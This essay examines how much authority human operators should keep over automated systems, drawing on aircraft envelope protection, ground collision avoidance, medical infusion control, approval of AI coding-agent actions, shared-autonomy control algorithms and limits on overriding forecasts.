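Designers often combine these forms. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a button for connecting a generator to the power grid that becomes easier to press as the two synchronise, a soft limit that depends on conditions. Its button for lowering a convertible's roof retracts when the driver puts the car in gear, so it is a hard limit while the car is moving. Some aircraft have a stick pusher, which forces the nose down to prevent a stall, and a disconnect switch that gives the pilot a right to stop it. Other designs cap the number of overrides or use an algorithm to filter the operator's steering.

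### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs before the control surfaces move, so software can keep the aircraft inside the envelope. According to Airbus (2023), its airliners have widely used this protection since the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, the software limits speed, climb and descent angles, banking and the load on the structure, and prevents the aircraft from stalling.

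An Airbus pilot cannot exceed the load limit of 2.5 G, or two and a half times the aircraft's normal weight. In a Boeing 777, warnings sound and the controls become heavier near the limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pulling harder. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reports that the 777 also has a protected switch that gives the pilot direct control, while Airbus aircraft had no single switch of this kind.

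The argument for a soft limit is that damaging an aircraft is better than hitting a mountain. The structure has a 50% safety margin, so it should survive about 3.8 G. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for a pilots' union, pointed out that structural integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Supporters of his view cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 31,000 feet in two minutes. The crew reached 5 G during the dive, which tore off parts of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco.

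John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would have given up height to keep its speed, so the dive would never have started. He also argued that a hard limit helps a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall, and the software finds the best angle, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. Evans reports that pilots lose less height this way than by flying the manoeuvre manually, and that a difference of 100 feet often determines whether people survive.

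Rogers proposed a compromise, a button that would add half a G per press, up to 3.5 G. Lauber objected that the extra load could turn a near-stall into a stall. Some simple physics shows when he would be right. The greatest load a wing can produce is roughly

(*V* / *V*ₛ)² G,

where *V* is the aircraft's speed and *V*ₛ is its stalling speed in level flight. Below about 1.6 times the stalling speed, the aircraft stalls before it reaches 2.5 G, so the button would be useless or harmful. To get the full 3.5 G, the aircraft would have to fly at almost 1.9 times its stalling speed. The hard limit therefore takes something useful from the pilot only at fairly high speeds, which is also where a pilot might meet a mountain with no time to turn.

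Accident statistics don't show whether hard or soft limits are better. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. But it includes the Boeing 777 and 787 among aircraft with such protection, and newer aircraft are also safer for many other reasons. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an industry safety recommendation, accepts either kind of limit in new designs.

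A hard limit works only as well as the measurements it relies on. Airbus's protections remain available after any single failure, but certain combinations of failures can disable some or all of them. The pilot then gains authority when the computers have become less reliable. This seems sensible, but it also means that pilots must fly without the lost protections in an emergency.

### The F-16's last-second rescue

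Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

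The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override the manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to help.

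FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction for people building open-source versions, describes a system whose designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with normal flying second, and preventing collisions third. If the software cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly a safe aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if a crash is merely possible, because pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

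That is why the system waits until the last moment. At a given speed, pulling out of a shallow dive at 5 G takes roughly a quarter of the height needed at 2 G, so a fighter's system can leave the pilot in control much longer than one in a small civil aircraft with a gentle autopilot. Waiting also means the system restricts the pilot very little, since the pilot may fly low, dive and turn hard, and the system acts only when almost no other recovery is left.

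The U.S. Air Force reports that in tests ending in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both are undated running totals from organisations that developed the system, and it is not certain that all of those pilots would have crashed without it. The FAA VAIL Project provides stronger evidence, reporting that in more than eight years of use, no F-16 with the system has had the kind of crash it is designed to prevent. Other air forces are adopting it. In December 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit Israel's F-16s with a system that takes control when a crash is imminent.

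LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, consider how small civil aircraft could use the same idea. They borrow a measure from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

risk ratio = (collisions not prevented + collisions caused) / collisions without the system.

If 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system, and it saves 90 of them but causes two new crashes, there are 12 crashes instead of 100, a ratio of 0.12. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement, but LeClair and colleagues want a stricter limit on crashes the system causes than on crashes it fails to prevent. They also require a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately, since it may sometimes activate wrongly. In their 53 test flights, the experimental version avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also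 exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

### When there is no time to intervene

An operator's authority is useful only if there is time to use it. The operator must notice the problem, decide what to do and act, and then the machine must respond. If this would take too long to prevent the harm, people have to exercise their authority in advance, by setting limits, choosing targets or deciding when the automation may act.

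LeClair and colleagues describe how US Air Force test crews apply this to dives. The crews treat a dive that leaves more than eight seconds to react as routine, and one that leaves less than two and a half as high risk. Below one and a half seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. While these crews are attentive professionals who know what is coming, a civilian pilot may be disoriented, and in that case LeClair and colleagues would accept automatic intervention earlier, with four to ten seconds left.

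Operators may respond more slowly than designers assume. Airliners carry a system that orders the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within two and a half if the order changed. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, pilots often don't respond in the way the system was designed for, which reduces the safety benefit. Airbus therefore connected the orders to the autopilot on some aircraft. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, notes that on the A380 the pilot can still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The pilot keeps authority, and the connection changes only what happens if the pilot does nothing.

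The nuclear industry has turned the time test into formal rules. Several European countries follow some version of the thirty-minute rule, which requires automatic systems to be able to manage without the operators for the first half-hour of an accident the plant is designed to withstand. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, instead sets the minimum times operators must be given to diagnose a problem and act. If they would have less time than that, the designers must automate the action.

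These rules limit what a plant may require of its operators, not what the operators may do. A thirty-minute rule on its own would not have stopped the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting back the emergency pumps. A lock on the pumps' controls would have stopped them, but it would also have kept an operator from shutting off a pump that was flooding the wrong part of the plant. A short delay or a second person's approval might be a better compromise if the plant can tolerate the wait.

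Average response times are a poor basis for the test. Suppose an alarm gives 30 seconds' warning and operators need 20 seconds on average, but one in ten needs more than 30. Operators would respond too late in a tenth of emergencies, even though the average leaves ten seconds to spare.

### Automatic control of blood pressure

Intensive care allows minutes rather than seconds. A nurse usually reads a patient's blood pressure from a monitor and adjusts a pump that delivers a drug. This is slow work. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, cite a study in which nurses with detailed instructions took a median of 32 minutes to stabilise patients. They built a controller that reads the monitor and sets the pump itself:

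infusion rate = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (*e* added up over time) + *K*₃ × (rate of change of *e*).

Here *e* is the gap between the patient's pressure and the target, and the *K*s are weights the designers choose. The first term responds to the present gap, the second raises the dose if the gap persists, and the third slows the correction as the pressure nears the target.

The researchers tested the controller in simulations, on a laboratory rig and on two anaesthetised pigs, but not yet on patients or against human operators. One pig, given a drug that lowers blood pressure, stayed within 5 mmHg of the target 94% of the time after the initial correction. The other, given a drug that raises blood pressure, did so only 57% of the time. That pig was undergoing surgery and had probably lost a lot of blood, so it needed a transfusion more than the drug.

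A clinician should take over in a failure like this one. The controller measures only pressure, so if a patient is bleeding, its second term keeps raising the dose of a drug that cannot fix the problem. The dose would also keep rising if a badly placed sensor gave a falsely low reading. Sriram and colleagues expect clinicians to override the controller when a component fails or the patient doesn't reach the target. They add that clinicians can sometimes spot a false reading because it doesn't match the patient's condition.

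A simple stop button would be a poor choice for a drug pump, since suddenly cutting off the drug could be as dangerous as giving too much. Sriram and colleagues suggest that the pump could instead switch to a "safe mode", delivering the drug at a fixed rate within set limits, and sound a loud alarm. This would give the clinician time to find out what went wrong.

Hospital pumps already have soft limits on dose and rate, which staff can override. In one study that Sriram and colleagues cite, 60% of infusions involved an error, such as staff bypassing these limits or entering the wrong dose. Most of the errors did no harm, and the figure doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistaken. Even so, it suggests a confirmation step offers little protection when staff see it many times a day. For a few drugs where a tenfold error could kill, a hard upper limit or a second nurse's approval is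 probably worth the inconvenience.

Patients with diabetes already use closed-loop insulin systems at home, which measure glucose and automatically adjust the insulin dose. Sriram and colleagues report that these systems keep patients on target more of the time and cause fewer comas from low blood sugar. However, the tubing that delivers the insulin can fail, so diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, is more common with these systems, though still rare. Patients therefore have good reason to take over when their glucose stays high even though the pump has recorded the right doses. They can replace the tubing and inject insulin by hand, which the controller cannot do.

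### Approving or interrupting an AI agent

People who use AI agents to write software or operate a computer can usually either approve each action or supervise the agent and interrupt it when necessary. Approving each action gives the user more authority in principle, but if an agent takes 200 actions and the user spends 15 seconds checking each one, the checks take 50 minutes.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of requests for permission. This could mean that most requests were harmless, or that people had stopped reading them. Either way, a user who has just approved 50 routine commands is less likely to notice that the next one deletes a database.

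Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that users rely less on approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Experienced users seem to be replacing approval with supervision rather than paying less attention. But they may also give the agent harder tasks, and the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm.

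The time test helps decide between the two. A user can interrupt an agent that is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach and lose little, but cannot stop an email that the agent writes and sends within a second. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that acts faster than its user can read is closer to level 7, where the person is told only after the action, than to level 6, where the person still has time to stop it. It therefore makes sense to let agents work freely on copies of files and anything else users can restore, and to require approval for payments, deletions and messages to other people. Users are also more likely to read approval requests when there are far fewer of them.

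### Who should have the final word

Some guidance rules out hard limits on the operator's authority. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend that users "must be able to take full control of the automated system", mainly because people must answer for what a system does even while the automation is in control. They cite the 737 MAX as a warning of what can happen when users can't take full control. Their recommendations come from a review of 120 articles and comments from practitioners, and they acknowledge that the recommendations still need testing in practice.

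Rogers argues instead that designers set a hard limit years before the emergency, based on the dangers they could think of, while the pilot can see the actual mountain. Lauber conceded that there were probably circumstances Airbus had not foreseen. If so, any hard limit will eventually block an order that would have saved lives.

The best argument for hard limits is that pilots may be unable to use an override in an emergency, or may use it wrongly. An unconscious pilot cannot take control, and a disoriented one may cancel the manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft. People still take part in the decision under a hard limit, because engineers, regulators and pilots can debate it for months beforehand, with better evidence than anyone has in the last two seconds of a dive. Lauber also noted that there were no data on which to base training for an override button, so airlines would have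 been giving pilots an authority they had not been trained to use.

In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for robots that work with people, and concluded that human override is the final layer of control when automatic safeguards fail. But some of the five specialists they interviewed described situations in which the robot must temporarily override the person, especially when there is an error or very little time.

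Much of the disagreement depends on how often operators correctly cancel a harmful automatic action and how often they wrongly cancel a necessary one, and designers can estimate both rates. Suppose that ten of 100,000 automatic pull-ups are false alarms that would crash the aircraft, and that pilots would cancel eight of those ten in time. If pilots also wrongly cancel one in every 1,000 necessary pull-ups, the override saves eight aircraft and loses about 100. If they wrongly cancel only one in 100,000, it saves eight and loses about one. Jalaeian and colleagues' rule is therefore right at the second error rate but would cause a large net loss of aircraft at the first.

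Without such estimates, it seems reasonable to let operators disconnect a system that acts on their behalf, as the F-16's designers did, because the system's sensors may be wrong. A hard limit needs stronger justification. The harm from exceeding it should be severe and irreversible, the system should be able to detect when its measurements are wrong, and operators should very rarely have good reason to exceed it. Airbus's stall protection probably meets this standard in normal operation, but MCAS did not because it relied on one sensor at a time.

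## Setting the limit in real-time control of machines

An airliner's load limit is the same on every flight. Software that helps a person steer a drone or robotic arm can instead set a new limit many times a second, because it can estimate the outcome of each possible movement from the machine's current position.

Such software often uses action values, which a program learns by trial and error. The value of an action, written *Q*(*a*), is the total reward expected if the program takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The designers define the reward, such as points for landing on a pad and a penalty for crashing. Tilting a drone sharply may bring it closer to the pad but still have a low value, because a crash usually follows.

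### The α rule

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used action values to limit what an operator can do. Their program subtracts the value of the worst available action from every value, so that the worst action scores 0. It then permits each action *a* whose adjusted value *Q*′ satisfies

*Q*′(*a*) ≥ (1 − *α*) × *Q*′(*a*\*),

where *a*\* is the best action, and carries out whichever permitted action is closest to the operator's input. The designer chooses *α* (alpha), which lies between 0 and 1.

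Suppose five actions have adjusted values of 10, 9, 6, 2 and 0.

| *α* | Lowest permitted value | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Only the best |
| 0.2 | 8 | 10 and 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10, 9 and 6 |
| 1 | 0 | All five |

If the operator orders the action worth 6, the program carries it out when *α* is 0.5. When *α* is 0.2, it substitutes whichever of the top two actions is more like the one ordered. In the researchers' main test, each action combined a steering direction with an engine setting, and the program judged similarity by counting how many of these two parts matched the order.

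The subtraction is necessary because action values are often negative. If the best value were −5, then 80% of it would be −4, and no action would reach the threshold. But the subtraction also means that one disastrous action makes the rule more lenient about all the others. If the worst action in the example were worth −90 instead of 0, the adjusted values would be 100, 99, 96, 92 and 0, and an *α* of 0.2 would permit four actions instead of two. *α* alone therefore does not measure the operator's authority, and a designer should also record how many actions it permits in practice.

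An *α* of 0.2 also does not limit the loss over a whole flight to 20%. The program calculates each action's value by assuming that every later action will be the best one, so small permitted losses can add up, as they did for the driver who took every permitted detour.

### Tests with simulated and human pilots

Reddy and colleagues tested the rule in Lunar Lander, a simple computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Only the pilot knew where the flags were, so the pilot had private information in the sense used earlier. The program had to work out the landing site from the pilot's inputs.

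The researchers first used simulated pilots with different faults. One reacted slowly, with an 85% chance of repeating its previous action. Another made random errors. A third fired the side thrusters towards the landing site but ignored gravity.

| Simulated pilot | *α* | Success, alone | Success, with help | Crashes, alone | Crashes, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to react | 0.8 | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
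| Random errors | 0.5 | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Side thrusters only | 0.2 | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The program alone succeeded in only 2.6% of attempts, since it had no way to find the flags, and crashed in 15.6%.

In a separate comparison of settings, the best *α* was about 0.5 for the first two pilots and 0 for the one that used only side thrusters. At 0, the program always took the action it rated best, so that pilot had no authority over any single movement. The pilot's inputs still determined where the spacecraft was heading, because the program used them as clues to the landing site.

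Twelve people then played the game with *α* set to 0.6, a value the researchers chose by judgement to suit the game's difficulty and an average player. Every participant succeeded more often and crashed less often with the program's help than without it. Assisted players also succeeded more often than the program alone, but they crashed more often. Setting *α* to 0.6 is therefore acceptable if the performance floor is the program's own success rate, but it gives players too much authority if they must not crash more often than the program.

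Four people also flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. The drone obeyed the person while they pressed a key (*α* = 1) and otherwise flew itself (*α* = 0). The participants tended to turn the camera towards the object and then leave the landing to the program. This seems better than any fixed value of *α* in between, because the person and the program each handled the part they were good at. Again, the teams both succeeded and crashed more often than the program alone.

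These experiments are eight years old and used very small neural networks, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current system could achieve. The method of choosing *α* still makes sense. A designer can run trials at several values, measure success and crashes separately, and keep the largest *α* that meets the minimum standard for both. The trials should use people like the eventual operators. The side-thruster pilot succeeded in 46% of attempts with a program trained with that pilot, but in none with a program trained with the slow-reacting pilot.

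### Limiting the machine instead

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, objected that *α* is a "black-box hyperparameter", a setting that someone has to tune without knowing what it will mean for the user. They reversed the problem. The user sets a cap, *c*, on how often the machine may intervene, and the program looks for the best performance within it:

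maximise expected reward, subject to expected interventions ≤ *c*.

An intervention here is any moment at which the machine replaces the person's action.

The researchers tried three ways to enforce the cap. The first was a fixed budget of interventions per attempt. Once the program had used it up, it had to carry out every order, even one that would crash the spacecraft. This worked badly for slow-reacting pilots, whose flights lasted longer and exhausted the budget. The second was a fixed penalty for each intervention, which generally gave the best scores for the fewest interventions. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, the program came close to the best possible score while intervening in 21% of steps. However, the right penalty depends on how the designers scaled the rewards, so it is no easier for a user to interpret than *α*.

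The third method adjusts the penalty automatically. If the user accepts interventions in 10% of steps, each intervention raises the penalty by 0.9 units and each step without one lowers it by 0.1, so the two balance when the machine intervenes once in ten steps. Users can understand this kind of setting, but the program tended to intervene often whatever the setting. Tan and colleagues, who used only simulated pilots, concluded that it does not suit people who want very little help.

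A cap on the automation's interventions protects the operator's control and lets performance vary. This is reasonable for a disabled person who wants to move a robotic arm as independently as possible, or wherever the operator must keep a minimum of authority for other reasons. Where a fall in performance could kill someone, the limit should instead protect performance and let the operator's control vary. Counting interventions also treats them all alike, although a pilot who loses control for 10% of a flight may lose it for the whole landing.

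*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) penalises how hard the automation steers instead of how often. It recommends a larger penalty, and so less help, for cautious drivers and in dense traffic. The recommendation for cautious drivers is easy to accept, but the one for dense traffic needs evidence, since a driver's mistake there can do a lot of damage.

The formula closest to balanced human control comes from Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. Their program adds a correction to the operator's input and learns to

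minimise the average size of the correction, subject to expected reward > *d*.

The threshold *d* sets the lowest acceptable performance, and the smallest correction leaves the operator the most control. The reward covers only what matters regardless of the operator's goal, mainly not crashing. In Lunar Lander, people succeeded in about 90% of attempts with this help.

In a simulated drone task, the results depended heavily on what the floor protected. Flying alone, a slow-reacting simulated pilot reached its target in 67.6% of flights and crashed in 23.4%. With help from a program trained on the same kind of pilot, it crashed in 0.8% of flights but reached the target in only 6.0%. The program had learned to hold the drone so steady that it hardly moved. This counted as an improvement because the program's reward did not include reaching the target. Some human participants had a milder version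 of this problem, running out of time while the program steadied the drone.

Schaff and Walter also found that the help depended heavily on the simulated pilot used in training. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with a simulated operator whose inputs stay close to recorded human inputs, and applies the approach to delicate work with real robots.

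### Changing only unsafe inputs

Some systems have no action values for the task. They let the operator do anything safe and change an unsafe input as little as possible. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) calls this the minimal intervention principle. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a program repeatedly simulates the near future before it acts.

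The program runs 60 to 100 times a second. Each time, it samples about 10,000 possible inputs, spread evenly over everything the operator could do. It predicts where each would lead over the next 25 or 30 time steps, discards any that would cause an accident, and carries out the remaining input closest to the operator's own. If the operator's input is safe, the one carried out is almost identical. For a two-wheeled balancing robot with inputs from −1 to 1, the difference is at most 0.0001.

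Twenty people drove this robot and a race car in simulation, with no task except to stay safe. Help significantly increased both the share of safe runs and the time before an accident. Participants were also much less cautious with help. They experimented more and drove at the edge of what was safe, and some deliberately tried to make the system fail. Comparing only accident rates could miss this change in behavior, which would matter if the protection ever stopped working.

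The program assumes that the operator will hold nearly the same input throughout the period it predicts. It therefore blocks some safe inputs, such as a sharp turn towards the edge of the road that the driver means to reverse a moment later. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption. Its method calculates in advance a set of states from which a safe next move always exists, even under the worst disturbance the designers allow for. During use, it makes the smallest change to the driver's input that keeps the machine inside that set, so the driver may head for a wall as long as there is still a way to avoid it.

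In their study, 66 people steered a simulated robot through a maze, and nobody collided while using the system. Participants also finished faster than they did without it, even though the comparison left out unassisted runs with collisions, and several wrote that they took shorter and bolder routes. They agreed more strongly with the system on that the robot had followed their actions, although the program had sometimes changed them. This is another reason not to measure authority by how people feel about it. The guarantee holds only if the designers know how the machine moves and can describe its motion with linear equations, a condition many machines do not meet. The system in *Safety with Agency* (2025) does not need such equations because it learns safety values from experience. In a realistic racing simulator, drivers reported more control with this system than with a conventional safety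 filter.

### Help that varies from moment to moment

A fixed *α* allows the same tolerance over an empty field as beside a wall. Much recent work tries to vary *α* or do without it.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) removes *α*. Its program replaces the person's action only if the program's own action has a higher value for every goal the person might have. In Lunar Lander, the program levels a spacecraft that is tipping over, because that is better for every landing site, but it leaves a leftward drift to the pilot, because drifting left is a mistake only for some sites.

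Eight people succeeded in 14% of landings on their own, 68.2% with a program that constantly adjusted their inputs, and 91.7% with one that adjusted them selectively. Crashes fell from 85.8% to 3.6% with constant help and to 8.2% with selective help. Constant help prevented more crashes partly because it also prevented successful landings, as many flights ran out of time or came down in the wrong place. Reddy and colleagues found the same conflict between success and safety, which a better method has reduced but not eliminated.

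*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a program that varies how strongly it helps a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program learned to help strongly (above 0.8) near obstacles and in narrow passages, and weakly (below 0.3) in open space or when the person's goal was unclear. Help averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People finished 26% faster than when they set the level of help themselves.

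*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested the opposite arrangement in a laboratory study of robots that doctors use to reach the brain through blood vessels. The AI navigated poorly by itself, but when clinicians chose the sections in which it would act, they succeeded slightly more often than when they controlled the robot directly. The two studies are compatible, because software can set the level of help well if its estimates of the situation are good, but the operator is probably the better judge of when to use an unreliable system. *SAPS* (2026), which blends a person's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model, adds that tests should measure how much effort the help still requires from the operator.

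### When taking over is worth its cost

In the systems described so far, the operator and the automation usually act together. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) considers machines that only one of the two can control at a time. Its model gives a threshold, *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is easy to misread as the share of control the operator should have.

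Suppose the automation is in control. Let *D* be the future cost the team would save if the person took over. Taking over costs the person *h*, mainly in attention, and a request by the automation to hand over costs *a*. Let *p* be the probability that the person really does override when the automation has not asked. There are then three options:

- Leave the automation in control, which saves nothing.
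- Rely on the person to override unasked, which saves *pD* − *h* on average.
- Arrange a handover, which is certain to happen and saves *D* − *h* − *a*.

The unasked override is better than leaving things alone if *pD* > *h*, so *D* must be greater than *h*/*p*. It is better than a handover if *pD* − *h* > *D* − *h* − *a*, so *D* must be less than *a*/(1 − *p*). Both can be true only if *h*/*p* < *a*/(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

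*p* > *h* / (*h* + *a*).

Banik and Hovakimyan use *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6 for *p*. With an attentive operator (*p* = 0.7), an unasked override is the best option when it would save between about 0.43 and 0.67. With a distracted operator (*p* = 0.4), it is never the best option, and the automation should ask for a handover whenever the saving exceeds 0.5, the combined penalty for the switch.

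The threshold concerns how likely the operator is to override, not how much authority the designer has granted. Both operators in the example have the same authority to take over. A *p* below the threshold is a reason to alert the operator or make taking over easier, as Banik and Hovakimyan suggest. They also suggest that a *p* consistently above it may mean the person intervenes too much, but that doesn't follow from the derivation, in which a higher *p* only makes a worthwhile override more likely to happen.

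An organisation could estimate *p* from its override log by dividing the number of unasked overrides by the number of opportunities for one. Banik and Hovakimyan propose this method but leave calibration on real operators to future work. Their test used a simulated person, with *p* preset to 0.3, 0.7 and then 0.4 as a simulated drone descended to a target height. Over 1,000 runs, the team's total cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than under constant human control and 11% lower than under constant automation. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, worse than constant control by either the person or the automation. This result is relevant to designers who plan to transfer authority when an error passes a fixed level, although it comes from a very simple simulation.

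### When the learned values are wrong

A limit based on action values is only as reliable as those values. In the example with five actions, if the action rated 2 were really the best, an *α* of 0.5 would block it every time the operator ordered it. McMahan and colleagues found that their values were poor in unfamiliar situations unless training began from many different starting points. Unfamiliar situations are also where an operator is most likely to have information the system lacks. Even accurate values don't help if the reward omits something important, as the delivery firm's planner omitted the school.

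One precaution is to block an action only if it would still be too poor after allowing for error in the ratings. If each rating could be wrong by 2, the action rated 6 might be worth 8, and the best action might also be worth only 8, so there is no firm reason to block the action rated 6 even when *α* is 0.2. The action rated 2 could be worth at most 4, which is below 6.4 (80% of 8), so the program can still block it. This gives the operator more authority where there is less evidence for the program's ratings, which seems right unless a mistake would be disastrous.

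Values can also mislead because they are calculated as if perfect actions will follow. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies this problem in chess, where a move that is excellent for a computer may lead to a position that a person can't handle. Its program recommends moves by how well a human player is likely to do afterwards. Similarly, a cautious approach with room for error may be better for a slow-reacting drone pilot than the path with the highest value.

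*Q-OIL* (2026) raises a further doubt about judging one action at a time. It examined when people took over from a robot and, much like the *α* rule, compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action. The ratio of the two values was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed for several steps. A rule that checks only the current action could therefore allow a long series of mediocre actions that any observer would have stopped. Designers could add a check on progress over the last few seconds.

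### When the operator changes goal

Many systems try to infer the operator's goal so they can help reach it. Aronson and Short (2024) showed in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* why one popular method responds slowly when the goal changes. The method keeps a score for each possible goal and adds to the scores with every input.

Suppose someone is guiding a robotic arm towards one of two cups, and each input towards the left cup adds one point to that cup's lead over the other. After 50 inputs the lead is 50. If the person then switches to the right cup, they need 50 inputs to level the scores, and until then the arm keeps favouring the left. The longer the person has pursued the old goal, the more inputs it takes to change to a new one.

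Aronson and Short propose that the program give older inputs less weight by multiplying the old scores by a number *k* below 1 before it adds each new input. If *k* is 0.9, the lead can never exceed 10 points, and seven inputs towards the right cup are enough to reverse it. But an unintended movement also has more influence. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes the same trade-off between a smooth measure of intention that reacts slowly and a quick one that is sensitive to noise. It combines the two with an adjustable weight.

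Other recent methods try to detect a change of intention directly. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot guiding a pedestrian treats an unexpected turn towards a café as a new goal and revises its route. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) adds a detector for such changes to a mobile robot with an arm, and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) allows for goals that change during the work, such as opening an oven. These methods should reduce the delay, but some is unavoidable because a single odd movement could be either a slip or a change of mind.

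Aronson and Short found a second problem that faster inference does not solve. The method chooses only actions that are best for some mixture of the goals on its list. If the list contains three cups on a table, the operator can bring the arm to any point inside the triangle the cups form, including places that are not on the list, but cannot move it out of the triangle. If the arm starts outside, it moves towards the triangle whatever the operator does with the joystick.

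Systems that only block unsafe inputs avoid both problems because they don't need to know the goal, but they also give less help in reaching it. Goal inference is therefore best suited to tasks with a few known, stable goals, and even then the operator should have a switch to turn it off and restore direct control.

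## Setting the limit for decisions made case by case

Software that steers a drone has to reset the operator's limit many times a second, but a pricing manager or a doctor decides one case at a time, often with minutes or days to think. That gives an organisation other ways to limit overrides. It can cap the size of each change, block changes that look harmful, ration overrides over a month, or give more authority to people who use it well.

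### Capping the size of a change

A cap on changes to a numerical forecast comes with a simple guarantee. If an operator may move the forecast by at most *c*, then

error after the change ≤ error before the change + *c*.

If the operator can move each score by at most *c* points, the average error cannot rise by more than *c*, however badly the operator chooses. If the performance floor allows the average error to be two points worse than the algorithm's, a cap of two points always meets it. This guarantee does not cover decisions with a cutoff, where moving a score by one point can turn a pass into a fail.

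*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that even such a tight cap can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. People often reject an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own are bigger. In the experiments, participants used nine facts about each high school student to predict how the student had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average.

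In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, most participants had to choose at the start between a model's 20 forecasts and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could replace any 10 of the 20.

An online experiment with 816 people then varied the cap. Of the participants who could change nothing, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those with a cap of 10 points, 71% with a cap of 5 and 68% with a cap of 2. All three groups with a cap made smaller errors on average than the group that could change nothing, because more people in them used the model.

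Forecasts improved because people accepted the model, not because they corrected it. In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model unchanged were significantly more accurate than those who could change its forecasts freely. For the next ten forecasts, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 points for those who changed the model's forecasts within a cap, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who changed it freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. After the first round, people with a cap were about as satisfied as people without one.

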